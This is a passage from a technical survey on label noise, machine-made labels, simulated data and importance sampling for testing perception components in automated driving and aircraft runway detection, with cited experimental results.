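Both remedies depend on the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues chose them by cross-validation, keeping the values that worked best on held-out data. A developer could also estimate them by having experts relabel a small sample. The theory requires that the two rates add up to less than 1 and are the same for every image in a class, but a pedestrian in fog is easier to overlook than one in sunshine. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) extends the theory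 to errors that vary in this way, but still requires the two rates to add up to less than 1 for every image. If annotators overlook most pedestrians in fog and never mark one that isn't there, the labels remain slightly informative, but correcting them requires the error rate for fog. An average over all weather would be too low for fog and too high for sunshine.

### Errors that follow the content of the image

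Deep learning can tolerate many random label errors, as Rolnick, Veit and colleagues reported in their 2017 paper *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. Recent experiments suggest that more realistic errors do more harm.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with ten methods designed for noisy labels. One of its seven datasets has about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. Ordinary training reached 94.4% accuracy on this dataset with random errors in 20% of the labels, and 93.8% with errors in 50%. The small drop is not very surprising, because random errors are spread across the eight other classes and the correct label remains by far the most common.

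These figures come from the best point in training. Networks tend to learn the common pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later. With 50% of labels wrong, accuracy averaged only 52.3% over the last five passes through the data. But developers can stop training in time without accurate labels. When Ma and colleagues used a noisy validation set to choose the stopping point, accuracy was 93.0%.

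They then kept the average error rate at 50% but made the errors plausible. A model trained on accurate labels scored each image, and they drew the wrong label from the other classes in proportion to those scores. The best accuracy from ordinary training fell to 76.6%. Some of the specialised methods did much better, and one of them, Co-teaching, reached 91.9%. It trains two networks at once, and each network selects the examples it fits most easily for the other to train on, on the assumption that wrong labels are hard to fit.

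Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created label errors that break this assumption. They degraded small photographs with blur, noise or low contrast and had four networks label them. When a photo of a dog loses so much contrast that only the outline remains, "cat" becomes a reasonable label.

| Source of the errors | Share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
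|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models labelling clear photographs | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Networks labelling photographs with added noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Networks labelling photographs with low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |

The table gives accuracies for networks trained on the clear photographs with the wrong labels attached. Ordinary training lost a few points, but Co-teaching lost more than 20. The errors were concentrated in single classes, and only 24% of the noisy photographs labelled "frog" were frogs. A network can learn such a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule, so detecting badly fitting labels does not filter it out. At error rates of about 10% and 20%, the source of the errors made little difference.

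Developers therefore can't choose a remedy by the error rate alone. Co-teaching worked well on the tissue images, but Ma and colleagues gave it the true error rate, which developers seldom know. When they tested all ten methods on real label errors, none beat the best result of ordinary training on either of two collections of retinal photographs, and only one did on chest X-rays.

### Dividing a fixed budget

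In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) studied whether to spend a budget on new examples or on relabelling old ones. Their first experiment trained networks to predict which of two poker hands was more likely to win, given both hands and the first three shared cards. The researchers labelled each example by dealing the last two cards and recording the winner, so labels were often wrong because the weaker hand had won by luck. They could deal again for the same hands and take a majority vote, or use the deal to label new hands. Networks trained on few deals per example learned faster at first but reached a lower peak, while too many deals per example made learning very slow.

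They repeated the test with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and added errors at fixed rates.

| Wrong labels | Best fixed number of labels per image | Highest accuracy target reached | Labels used to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 99.3% | 63 million |
| 40% | 5 | 99.3% | 52 million |
| 60% | 11 | 99.3% | 46 million |
| 80% | 15 | 99.0% | 43 million |

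With 80% label errors, networks trained on one or three labels per image learned nothing. The exact rankings are less trustworthy, because reaching 99.3% oddly took more labels with 20% errors than with 60%.

The result also conflicts with the simple formula. With two classes and 20% errors, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and is worth 0.63 of an accurate label. Three single labels on three different images are worth 1.08, so labelling new images should be better whenever a new image costs no more than a relabel. But MNIST soon runs out of new images. At 20% errors, the best run used more than 1,000 labels per image, and Bertram and colleagues discarded the old labels on every pass. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to present noisy labels to a network during training than about how to spend an annotation budget. Poker offers far more new examples,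 and relabelling helped there too, so the formula probably leaves out something about how networks train.

Bertram and colleagues saved more by requesting labels for each image only until one answer stood out. At 20% errors, this cut the number of labels needed from 63 million to 15 million, but at 60% errors it was no longer the best rule. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, also took each annotator's past accuracy into account. In their simulation, 15,000 labels from fairly accurate annotators covered about 4,500 images, compared with 3,000 under a majority vote of five, at nearly the same error rate. The simulated annotators made mistakes independently, though. Real annotators who follow the same faulty guide will agree on the same wrong label, and a vote or a confidence score will then make it look reliable.

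Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared two sources of labels with different prices. They set the price of an accurate label at $1 and that of a weak one at $0.10, in a fictitious currency. A small language model produced the weak labels, and a larger one, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak and then on accurate labels. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about text. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

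- Up to $64, weak labels alone worked best.
- At $256 and $512, a mixture beat either kind alone.
- From $1,024, accurate labels alone worked best.

The formula for random errors does not predict these three regimes. It treats one accurate label as worth a fixed number of noisy ones, so the same kind of label should be the better choice at every budget. The better choice probably changes because the small model's errors were partly systematic. The larger model can learn the task cheaply from weak labels, but once it has learned all it can from them, more of them add little. Accurate labels can then correct the errors it learned from the weak ones.

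Larger models also needed fewer accurate labels. In a separate test, 70.2% of the weak labels were right. If the errors were random, it would take about six weak labels to match one accurate label, so weak labels at a tenth of the price would be the better buy. For GPT-4o-mini, however, accurate labels gave better results at every budget tested, and ten of them were enough for 92% accuracy. The dollar thresholds therefore apply to a particular model from 2024 and would probably be lower for a current one.

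### What carries over to perception

A later experiment comes closer to a car's perception component because the network had to locate objects. In *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026), a network searched electron microscope images for small deposits. Training on crowdsourced labels gave an average precision of 48.4%, compared with 70.1% for pathologists' labels. Correcting a selection of the crowdsourced labels raised average precision to 67.2%, at 73% less than the cost of the pathologists' labels. This supports a mixed budget, but it doesn't show how much extra data would make up for noisier labels in street scenes.

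The thresholds from the text experiments are even less likely to transfer. Llama-3 had already been pretrained on a great deal of text, and Mallen and Belrose think further training mostly brought out knowledge the model already had. A network that processes lidar data may have much less to draw on. Their benchmarks were also not reliable enough to test accuracies above 99%, and the limit on false detections for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, is stricter than that. At that level, accurate labels might matter more because they settle borderline cases.

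Perception labels can also have errors that yes-or-no labels cannot, such as a box in the wrong place. Justo Miro and colleagues corrected misplaced boxes around fast vehicles. They think detectors might do better if each box included the time at which the lidar hit the object, because the network would not also have to infer the object's motion, but they did not train a detector to check this.

### How a good average can hide a failure

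In all these experiments, a network can keep its average accuracy and still get worse at recognising rare cases. Suppose that images which may show a child at night make up 2% of the training data, and annotators mislabel 40% of them and no other images. The overall error rate is only 0.8%. A developer who puts that figure into the formula will conclude that 3% more data is enough, but 25 times as many night images are needed. If the network then misses half of the children at night instead of a tenth, and these children are 2% of the pedestrians in the test, the overall detection rate falls by less than one percentage point.

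*CARE* (2026) notes that rare classes often have higher label error rates, and that correcting labels helps little if it misses those classes, even when the overall error rate drops a lot. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined errors confined to small subgroups, such as waterbirds photographed on land. It found that accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup could drop sharply at a moderate overall error rate, even with a method designed for noisy labels.

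Some methods for handling wrong labels make matters worse. Ma and colleagues tested Co-teaching on images of skin lesions with 20% wrong labels. Correct examples of two rare lesion types were so hard to fit that the method treated them as errors and discarded them all early in training, and its accuracy on both types was zero. Another method, DISC, was trained on retinal photographs labelled by community health workers. It did well on healthy eyes but had almost no success with any stage of diabetic eye disease. Its overall accuracy over the last training passes was 45.2%, close to the 46.4% of ordinary training, so overall accuracy did not reveal that the method was useless for screening.

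*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification* points out that most methods for noisy labels aim at overall accuracy and do not allow for one kind of error being worse than another. For automatic braking, developers would need to measure missed pedestrians separately, by group and by lighting. Jo and colleagues propose giving more weight to training examples that resemble a small validation set in which the rare groups are well represented. Their method can work with noisy training labels, but the validation set needs accurate labels and a record of each case's group, so someone still has to find the rare cases and label them carefully.

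## Labels produced by other models

Rare cases need careful labels, but people cannot label everything a large fleet records. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) report in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* that large annotation projects now use offline labelling models to cut costs. These models process a recording after the drive and can be more accurate than the model in the car.

### Labelling with hindsight

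A car's perception component has a fraction of a second to process each frame and can use only what the sensors have recorded so far. An offline model has neither limit. If a pedestrian is half hidden by a parked van and steps into full view four seconds later, the offline model can use the later view to label the pedestrian in the earlier frames. It can also be larger and combine lidar with camera images. Most offline labeling systems detect objects, track them and then refine their bounding boxes, according to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes with Point Cloud* (2026).

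Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe an early version from Waymo. It works on lidar recordings of about 20 seconds:

1. A network searches each frame for objects, using lidar points from several consecutive scans. It processes the scene at ten different rotations and merges the results, which would take too long in a moving car.
2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
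3. For each object, the software cuts out the lidar points in and just around its boxes, from every frame in which it appears.
4. A simple classifier uses the whole track to tell whether the object moved. For vehicles, it is right more than 99% of the time.
5. If the object stood still, a network merges all its points into one dense cloud and fits a single box. If it moved, another network refines the box in each frame, using the points from neighbouring frames and the path of the boxes.

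On selected recordings, Qi and colleagues found these labels as good as human ones or slightly better. But the comparison favoured the pipeline, which had the whole recording. *DetZero* (2023) reports that the people relabelled single frames and were scored on their agreement with Waymo's released labels, which came from annotators who could look at several frames.

*Once Detected, Never Lost* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended each track backwards as well as forwards, because an object that appears in one frame must have been somewhere before. The system completely missed only 0.48% of vehicles, a figure that does not cover pedestrians. It cannot recover an object that the first detector misses in every frame, because there is no track to extend.

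*DetZero* was trained on 79 hand-labelled recordings and then labelled another 719. Its labels were weaker for pedestrians and left out some that people had marked, such as distant ones that were hard to see. A detector trained on these labels produced fewer false positives than one trained on human labels alone, but a detector that has learned to ignore faint, distant figures will probably also miss more real people.

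### What a confidence threshold keeps and loses

A labelling model gives each bounding box a confidence score, and developers keep the boxes above some threshold. With a high threshold, most of the boxes kept are right, but many objects have no label, and the network being trained treats them as background. More data cannot correct this one-sided error. A lower threshold leaves fewer objects unlabelled but lets in more wrong boxes.

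Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* by labelling images with three ready-made models that find the objects named in a text prompt. One of their datasets, BDD, has 70,000 driving images for training, with about 1.29 million human-labelled boxes. They trained a small detector, YOLO11n, on the machine-made labels alone and tested it against human labels. The table shows the results for one labelling model, YOLO-World.

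| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Boxes that match a human label | Human-labelled objects found | Average precision of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 401,485 | About 80% | 25.1% | 0.271 |
| 0.5 | 148,782 | 91.0% | 10.5% | 0.259 |
| 0.8 | 21,053 | 94.5% | 1.5% | 0.247 |

The same detector scored 0.434 when trained on human labels. The highest of these three thresholds gave the most precise labels and the worst detector in every comparison of the three, on BDD and three other datasets.

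The average fell surprisingly little when 98.5% of the objects had no correct label. The score for pedestrians fell more, from 0.427 to 0.319. Average precision may also understate the damage, because it depends on how a detector ranks its boxes. A detector whose confidence levels have become too low can still score well, but an automatic brake has to act at a fixed level of confidence.

A threshold that works well for one labelling model can be useless for another. At a threshold of 0.8, the labelling model Grounding DINO produced only 655 boxes in all 70,000 images, and the detector trained on those boxes scored zero.

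### Missing riders and motorcycles

YOLO-World labelled the BDD training images in about 19 minutes, using $0.29 of computing time. Griffin and colleagues estimate that people would need 2,500 hours to label the same images, and that an annotation service would charge about $46,000.

The quality varied greatly by class. The next table compares human labels with the best result for each class from nine combinations of labelling model and threshold, so it overstates the quality of the machine-made labels.

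| Class in BDD | Human labels | Best machine-made labels | Share of the human-label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.739 | 0.607 | 82% |
| Person | 0.511 | 0.427 | 84% |
| Bus | 0.528 | 0.448 | 85% |
| Bicycle | 0.333 | 0.251 | 75% |
| Rider | 0.313 | 0.044 | 14% |
| Motorcycle | 0.320 | 0.044 | 14% |

Detectors trained on human labels found riders and motorcycles about as well as bicycles, so rarity alone does not explain the collapse. Some labelling models marked no riders at any threshold. Griffin and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous class names in the prompts, which used BDD's own terms, such as "rider" and "motor". They think more descriptive names would probably recover the missing labels.

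That is plausible for motorcycles, where the prompt was a poor name for a common object. Riders are harder because the model must also distinguish, as BDD does, between a person and a person on a bicycle or motorcycle. In either case, a developer must first notice that the labels are missing. Griffin and colleagues could do this only because BDD already had human labels.

### Labels from the roadside

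Roadside sensors can supply training labels as well as reference data, because they detect pedestrians hidden from the car. In *When the City Teaches the Car*, Xu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea only in the CARLA driving simulator, with 12 roadside units in each of four towns.

Roadside units with fixed lidars produced all the labels, so nobody had to label data by hand. A fixed lidar records the same road and buildings all day, so points that come and go probably belong to road users. Each unit trained its own detector on clusters of such points and sent the detector's bounding boxes to passing cars. The cars stored the boxes as labels for their own lidar data and later used them to train a detector that works without the roadside units.

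In the main test town, this detector reached an average precision of 82.3% for cars, compared with 94.4% for the same network trained on the simulator's exact labels. For pedestrians, the figures were 79.3% and 91.8%. These results are for perfect communication. When Xu, Yoo and colleagues added position errors of about 20 cm, small heading errors and a delay of a tenth of a second, the score for cars barely changed, but the score for pedestrians fell to 52.3%. The share of correct pedestrian labels dropped from 74% to 24%. A 20 cm shift is a large part of a person's width but hardly matters for a box around a car.

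Better roadside detectors would not solve this problem. Detectors trained on the simulator's exact labels gave an even lower pedestrian score, 35.9%, under the same noise. Adjusting the boxes to fit the car's own lidar points helped only a little.

The method also discards boxes that contain few of the car's lidar points. This raised the average score, but it removes the boxes for many of the hidden pedestrians for whom a second viewpoint would help most.

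*Drones as Annotators* (2026) used drone images to label real lidar recordings made on the ground. Detectors trained on these labels were competitive with conventionally trained ones when the test required only moderate overlap between boxes.

### Labels for hidden objects

Software can estimate where a hidden object went even without a second viewpoint. Papais, Wang and colleagues found in *BeyondSight* (2026) that about 30% of objects in nuScenes return no lidar or radar signal at any given moment. Researchers usually drop such objects from training and testing. Papais and colleagues kept 266,000 existing boxes that contain no sensor points and generated about 130,000 more. If an object reappeared, their software fitted a smooth path between the two sightings. Otherwise, a forecasting model or a simple motion formula continued the path.

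The error of the generated labels was measured by removing stretches of track in which the object was visible, reconstructing them and comparing the result with the original boxes.

| Generated labels | Average position error | Error exceeded by the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden for 0 to 2 seconds | 0.14 m | 0.33 m |
| Hidden for 2 to 4 seconds | 0.52 m | 1.41 m |
| Hidden for 4 to 6 seconds | 1.11 m | 3.22 m |
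| Pedestrians | 0.37 m | 0.95 m |
| Vehicles | 0.73 m | 1.92 m |
| Stationary objects | 0.05 m | 0.14 m |
| Objects moving straight ahead | 1.09 m | 2.92 m |

Later observations help here too, with an average error of 0.24 m when the object reappeared and 0.56 m when it did not. The overall average of 0.50 m understates the error for moving objects, because more than half of the labels belong to stationary objects.

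Papais and colleagues exclude abrupt manoeuvres behind an obstacle, such as a sudden stop or turn, but these often make a hidden pedestrian dangerous. If a child walks behind a van, stops and then runs into the road, a smooth path between the sightings before and after gives the wrong position for the time the child was hidden.

### Finding and correcting label errors automatically

Models can also check existing labels. A detector runs on the labelled images, and software lists the predicted boxes that match no label. A scoring method then estimates how likely each box is to reveal a real labelling error, and people review the most likely cases. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm use automatic checks on machine-made labels because the errors are unpredictable, which makes purely human review slow.

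Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how many errors this approach finds in the pedestrian labels of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. They first built a more reliable set of reference labels for 1,497 images. Several annotators searched each image for people, and at least 11 others answered each question about what a box contained. The original labels included 896 pedestrians. Under strict criteria, they found another 206 who had no box or a badly placed one, which is at least 18% of the combined total.

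The main test of the automatic methods included 330 such errors. The detector Cascade R-CNN proposed boxes for 260 of them and another detector, YOLOX, for 186, leaving 21% and 44% unfound. When Penquitt and colleagues included smaller pedestrians, up to 66% remained unfound. The scoring methods could not recover these errors, because reviewers see only the boxes that a detector proposes. Reviewing only the detectors' most confident boxes worked even less well, revealing very few errors.

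Penquitt and colleagues conclude that poor corrections can add more errors than they remove. The cheapest check asked 11 people only whether the object was a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing introduced far fewer.

### Probably approximately correct labels

None of these methods tells a developer how many wrong labels remain. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a procedure that does limit the number, using expert labels for a random sample. It works as follows:

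1. The developer chooses a limit ε on the share of wrong labels in the dataset and an acceptable risk α of exceeding it. Both might be 5%.
2. The labelling model gives each item a label and an uncertainty score.
3. Experts label a random sample of the items.
4. For each possible threshold u, the developer counts the sampled items that have an uncertainty of u or less and a wrong machine-made label. Dividing by the sample size gives an estimate of L(u), the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset if every machine-made label up to u is accepted. A standard formula then gives an upper bound on L(u) at confidence 1 − α.
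5. The developer finds the lowest threshold at which this bound exceeds ε. Experts label every item at or above it, and the machine-made labels below it stay.

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 items and the uncertainty scores come in steps of 0.1. Thirty sampled items have wrong labels and scores of 0.3 or lower, so the estimate is 3.0% and the upper bound is about 3.9%. Raising the cutoff to 0.4 increases the number of wrong labels to 42 and the upper bound to about 5.2%. With a limit of 5%, the developer accepts labels with scores up to 0.3 and sends the rest to experts.

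Trying many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, because L(u) never falls as u rises. The procedure can exceed the limit ε only if the bound is too low at the first threshold where the true L(u) passes ε, and the chance of that is at most α. The guarantee also holds when the uncertainty scores are inaccurate, but more items then go to the experts.

With both settings at 5%, the method saved 60% of the expert labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 95% of repeated trials, the share of wrong labels was no higher than 4.7%, compared with 21.7% for the model's labels alone. When the task was to judge the political bias of news articles, GPT-4o mislabeled 38% of the articles, and the method saved only 14% of the expert labels. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article increased the saving to 42%.

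The guarantee covers only the total error, so it doesn't protect any single class. If riders make up 1% of the objects and the model confidently mislabels all of them, these errors add only one percentage point to the total, which can still fall within a 5% limit. Candès and colleagues describe a group on which a model is always wrong but reports low uncertainty, though their main concern is the expert labels wasted on another group, where the model is right but unsure. A developer could set a separate limit for each important class, but each class would then need its own expert-labeled sample.

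Perception poses a further difficulty because the procedure starts from a list of items with machine-made labels, and a pedestrian without a box is not on that list. To find missing boxes, developers would have to treat whole images or fixed regions as the items and ask experts whether every pedestrian in them has a box.

### When the labelling model and the component share blind spots

Machine-made labels are most dangerous when developers use them to test a component that makes the same mistakes as the model that produced them. The two can easily share mistakes if they learned from the same human labels, use the same sensors or have similar designs, and they almost inevitably will if one trained on the other's output.

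Suppose a test contains 10,000 pedestrians. The component misses 200 of them, a true miss rate of 2%, and the labelling model fails to label 100. The measured miss rate depends on how many pedestrians both models miss.

| | Unrelated misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians without a label | 100 | 100 |
| Unlabelled pedestrians whom the component also misses | 2 | 90 |
| Labelled pedestrians whom the component misses | 198 | 110 |
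| Measured miss rate, out of 9,900 labels | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Pedestrians on whom the two models disagree | 296 | 120 |

When the labelling model and the component being tested miss the same pedestrians, they agree more often and the test is less accurate. It is even less accurate for the people most at risk. For example, all 100 unlabelled pedestrians in a test set might belong to a group of 200 people in dark clothing at night. If the component misses 90 of those 100 and 10 of the other 100, it misses half of the group, but the test shows a miss rate of 10% for the group because it counts only labelled pedestrians.

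On BDD, some labelling models marked no riders at all, so a test based on their labels would have contained no labelled riders. The failure to detect riders would have been missing from the results instead of appearing as a score of zero.

The hidden-object labels carry a similar risk. Papais and colleagues trained a driving model on them and tested its detection of hidden objects against labels made by the same procedure. The driving model and the forecasting model behind some of the labels were both adapted from an earlier system, SparseDrive. If both wrongly predict that a hidden pedestrian will keep walking, the error will be scored as a correct detection. Their planning test is better evidence because it used the path the recording car drove. The average error of the planned path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres.

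Developers can reduce the overlap, but each method works only against certain errors. Later frames help with pedestrians who are briefly hidden or far away, and a drone or roadside sensor helps with those the car's sensors never detect. Neither helps if all the models learned from labels made under a guide that leaves out people on scooters. To find omissions that the models share, people have to label a random sample of recordings using a guide that covers the doubtful cases, without seeing the machine-made boxes. Developers can also use these labels to correct the test estimate.

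## Simulated data and the gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can label every image correctly without human annotators, because the software that draws a pedestrian behind a parked van already contains that pedestrian's exact position. It can also produce as many images as a developer wants, including scenes too dangerous to stage. Simulated images are therefore easier to obtain in large numbers than hand-labelled recordings, but it is less certain how closely they match reality.

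Even the labels are exact only for the scene that the simulator draws. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated images of airport runways with five programs. They started from a public database of runway corners, but its coordinates were typically a few metres off, and each program placed the same runway slightly differently. An offset of a few metres at one corner made a label unusable, so they rendered every runway end from directly above in each program, located the corners with a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images, and built a separate set of coordinates for each program. Labelling all the images from one program then took a few minutes.

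### Hand-built, reconstructed and generated scenes

Engineers build traditional simulators by hand from three-dimensional models of roads, buildings and people, a model of each sensor, and rules for how everything moves. The simulator returns sensor data with exact labels, and the other road users can react to the car under test. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a dataset that uses the CARLA driving simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports, with glare and heavy fog. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft landing simulator that takes in the airport, flight path and sensor settings and returns stereo images, motion measurements and the aircraft's true position relative to the runway.

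Hand-built simulators fail to reproduce anything their builders did not model. The simulator used for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, had cones and spheres in place of real roadside objects. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) lists friction, changes in light, sensor noise and sensor delays among the details that idealised simulators often leave out.

Reconstruction software fits a three-dimensional model to recordings of a real place. For a street, these are the camera images, the lidar points and the path of the recording car. Developers can then view the scene from a slightly different position or add another vehicle. The picture gets worse as the viewpoint moves away from the recorded path, because the recordings don't show the surfaces that come into view. The original shadows and weather also tend to stay in the scene.

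Virtual globes such as Google Earth do something similar with satellite images. Bougacha and colleagues had to discard images in which runway markings were missing or the runway surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. Virtual globes also can't simulate clouds and offer little support for night scenes.

Generative world models learn from recorded driving to produce video. The largest model in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* has 9 billion parameters. It takes one video frame and a path for the car and generates a 25-frame clip lasting less than three seconds. The clip comes without labels, so labelling remains a problem. The training method also doesn't guarantee that a generated pedestrian will move in a physically possible way.

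Such models could generate dangerous cases that a test fleet could never safely record, but they learn from ordinary recordings, in which these cases are scarce. In an experiment with a smaller model, the researchers cut the pool of distinct training footage from 5,500 hours to 55, and the validation loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. This loss is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it may barely change if a model fails to learn the rare events in the 5,445 hours that were removed.

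### Appearance, behaviour and frequency

Liu and David use the common term "reality gap" for the difference between simulated and real conditions. This gap has at least three parts, and developers need different real data to measure each.

The first is appearance, or how the scene looks in the sensor data. Developers can measure it by running the same perception component on simulated and real images and comparing the error rates. Comparing the images directly takes less work. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and software calculates the distance between the simulated and real collections. Zhu and colleagues point out that the result depends on the chosen network, and that a small overall distance does not prove that the simulated images cover the variation in the real ones. For example, a simulator might produce realistic daytime streets but no night streets,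 which separate scores for realism and coverage would reveal.

Behaviour matters most for the decision component. Developers can let simulated road users interact and compare their speeds, distances and crashes with those of real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a traffic model checked this way produced crashes at realistic rates and in a realistic mix of types. This is a demanding test because crashes are very rare in ordinary driving data. But the model bases a driver's next action only on the current situation, which leaves out someone who has grown impatient after a minute behind a slow car. People may also treat an automated car differently from the human drivers in the recordings.

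The remaining part is frequency, or how often each situation occurs. Developers can count situations in the simulator and in recorded driving and compare the shares. The shares won't match if the tests use a fixed list of scenarios, because such a list isn't designed to reflect how often situations arise on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) notes that these tests therefore can't provide a crash rate. For example, if a car crashes in three of 100 hand-picked scenarios, the 3% is not an estimate of how often it would crash on the road.

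### Synthetic runways for landing aircraft

A camera-based landing system first has to find the runway in the image. Real footage is expensive because it requires flights, and nobody can freely fly approaches in dangerous conditions to collect it. For *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) instead generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio. Once someone enters the coordinates of a runway's four corners, software can project them into any number of views.

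The original *LARD* dataset has a training set of 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. Its test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Later versions of the dataset contain more than 1,800 real images. *LARD 2.0* has about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 airports.

A large number of images does not guarantee the right mix. The first version of LARD covered only landings at single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only about 64% of 12,212 LARD training images fell inside a formal operational design domain.

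*YOLO-RWY* (2024) directly measures the gap for a detector trained only on LARD's synthetic images. Its average precision was 76.0% on synthetic test images, 61.1% on real images of normal landings and 41.3% on real images of difficult landings. Further training that included real images raised the figure for difficult landings to 57.9%. The drop from synthetic to real images reflects camera position as well as appearance. The real cameras sat in different positions in the cockpit, so the runways appear in different parts of the image.

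Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) compared real and synthetic training data more directly in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. The real training images came from cameras on an aircraft in daytime, and the synthetic ones came from the flight simulator X-Plane 12. They tested every detector on 200 real daytime images and most detectors on 200 real night images as well. All the test images came from eight airports that were not in the training data.

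| Training images | Average precision, real day | Average precision, real night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all day | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| 10,000 synthetic, all day | 59.0% | Not tested |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them night | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic, all day | 65.3% | Not tested |
| 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic, half of the synthetic ones night | 66.8% | 43.4% |

Training on synthetic images worked as well by day as training on real ones, but the synthetic set had ten times as many images and covered 199 airports instead of 19. The network had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The synthetic images may have had more accurate labels too, because the real images were labelled automatically from satellite positions, which can be wrong if the equipment is badly calibrated.

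The night results show the effect of how often a condition appears in training. The real training set contained no night images, and training on synthetic ones nearly tripled the score on real night footage. The score was still far below the daytime level, and the developers could measure this only because they had 200 real night images.

Bougacha and colleagues also tested detectors across simulators. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the four other programs, while a detector trained on all five sources had the best average. This suggests that mixing simulators keeps a detector from learning the quirks of any one simulator. Every test image was synthetic, so the experiment does not measure the gap between simulation and reality. Chigot and colleagues trained on X-Plane images and got good results on real ones, so a poor score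 on satellite-based images does not necessarily predict a poor score on camera footage.

### Making rare dangers frequent

In a simulator that tests a car with realistic event frequencies, dangerous events are as rare as on a real road. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van right in front of the car once in 10,000 km, and the car hits the pedestrian 2% of the time. To see 20 collisions, a developer has to simulate 1,000 such events, which takes 10 million km.

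The developer can instead make the event a thousand times as common, so that it happens once every 10 km, and then correct the count by weighting each simulated kilometre. The weight is the real-road probability of what happened in that kilometre divided by its probability in the simulator. The table assumes that at most one such event happens per kilometre.

| | Kilometres with the event | Kilometres without it |
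|---|---|---|
| Probability on the road | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the simulator | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 0.001 | 1.111 |
| Distance in a run of 10,000 km | 1,000 km | 9,000 km |
| Collisions | 20 | 0 |
| Weighted collisions | 0.02 | 0 |

Dividing 0.02 by 10,000 km gives two collisions per million km, the same rate as in the unaltered simulation, from a thousandth of the distance.

The reduction in testing applies only to collisions caused by the event that the developer made more common. If the car had also crashed once in the 9,000 ordinary kilometres, the estimate would have risen by about 111 collisions per million km. Even with no crash in those kilometres, the 95% upper confidence bound for ordinary driving is about 333 collisions per million km. This matters because failures also occur in ordinary conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of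 Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Statisticians call this technique importance sampling, and earlier researchers had used it to test cars in short lane-change scenarios. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a paper in *Nature*, extended it to continuous traffic with many vehicles. Their method works as follows:

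1. Recorded driving supplies P(u|s), the natural probability that a driver in situation s makes manoeuvre u.
2. A neural network chooses the moments at which a nearby vehicle becomes more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. This gives an altered probability q(u|s). The other vehicles keep their natural behaviour.
3. At every time step, the software divides P(u|s) by q(u|s). The product of these ratios over the whole drive is the drive's weight.
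4. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all drives that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of drives.

The network was hard to train because almost all moments in traffic have no bearing on a crash. Feng and colleagues removed those moments, more than 99% of the time steps, from the training data.

The next table shows how many test drives they needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

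| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per drive | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per drive | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

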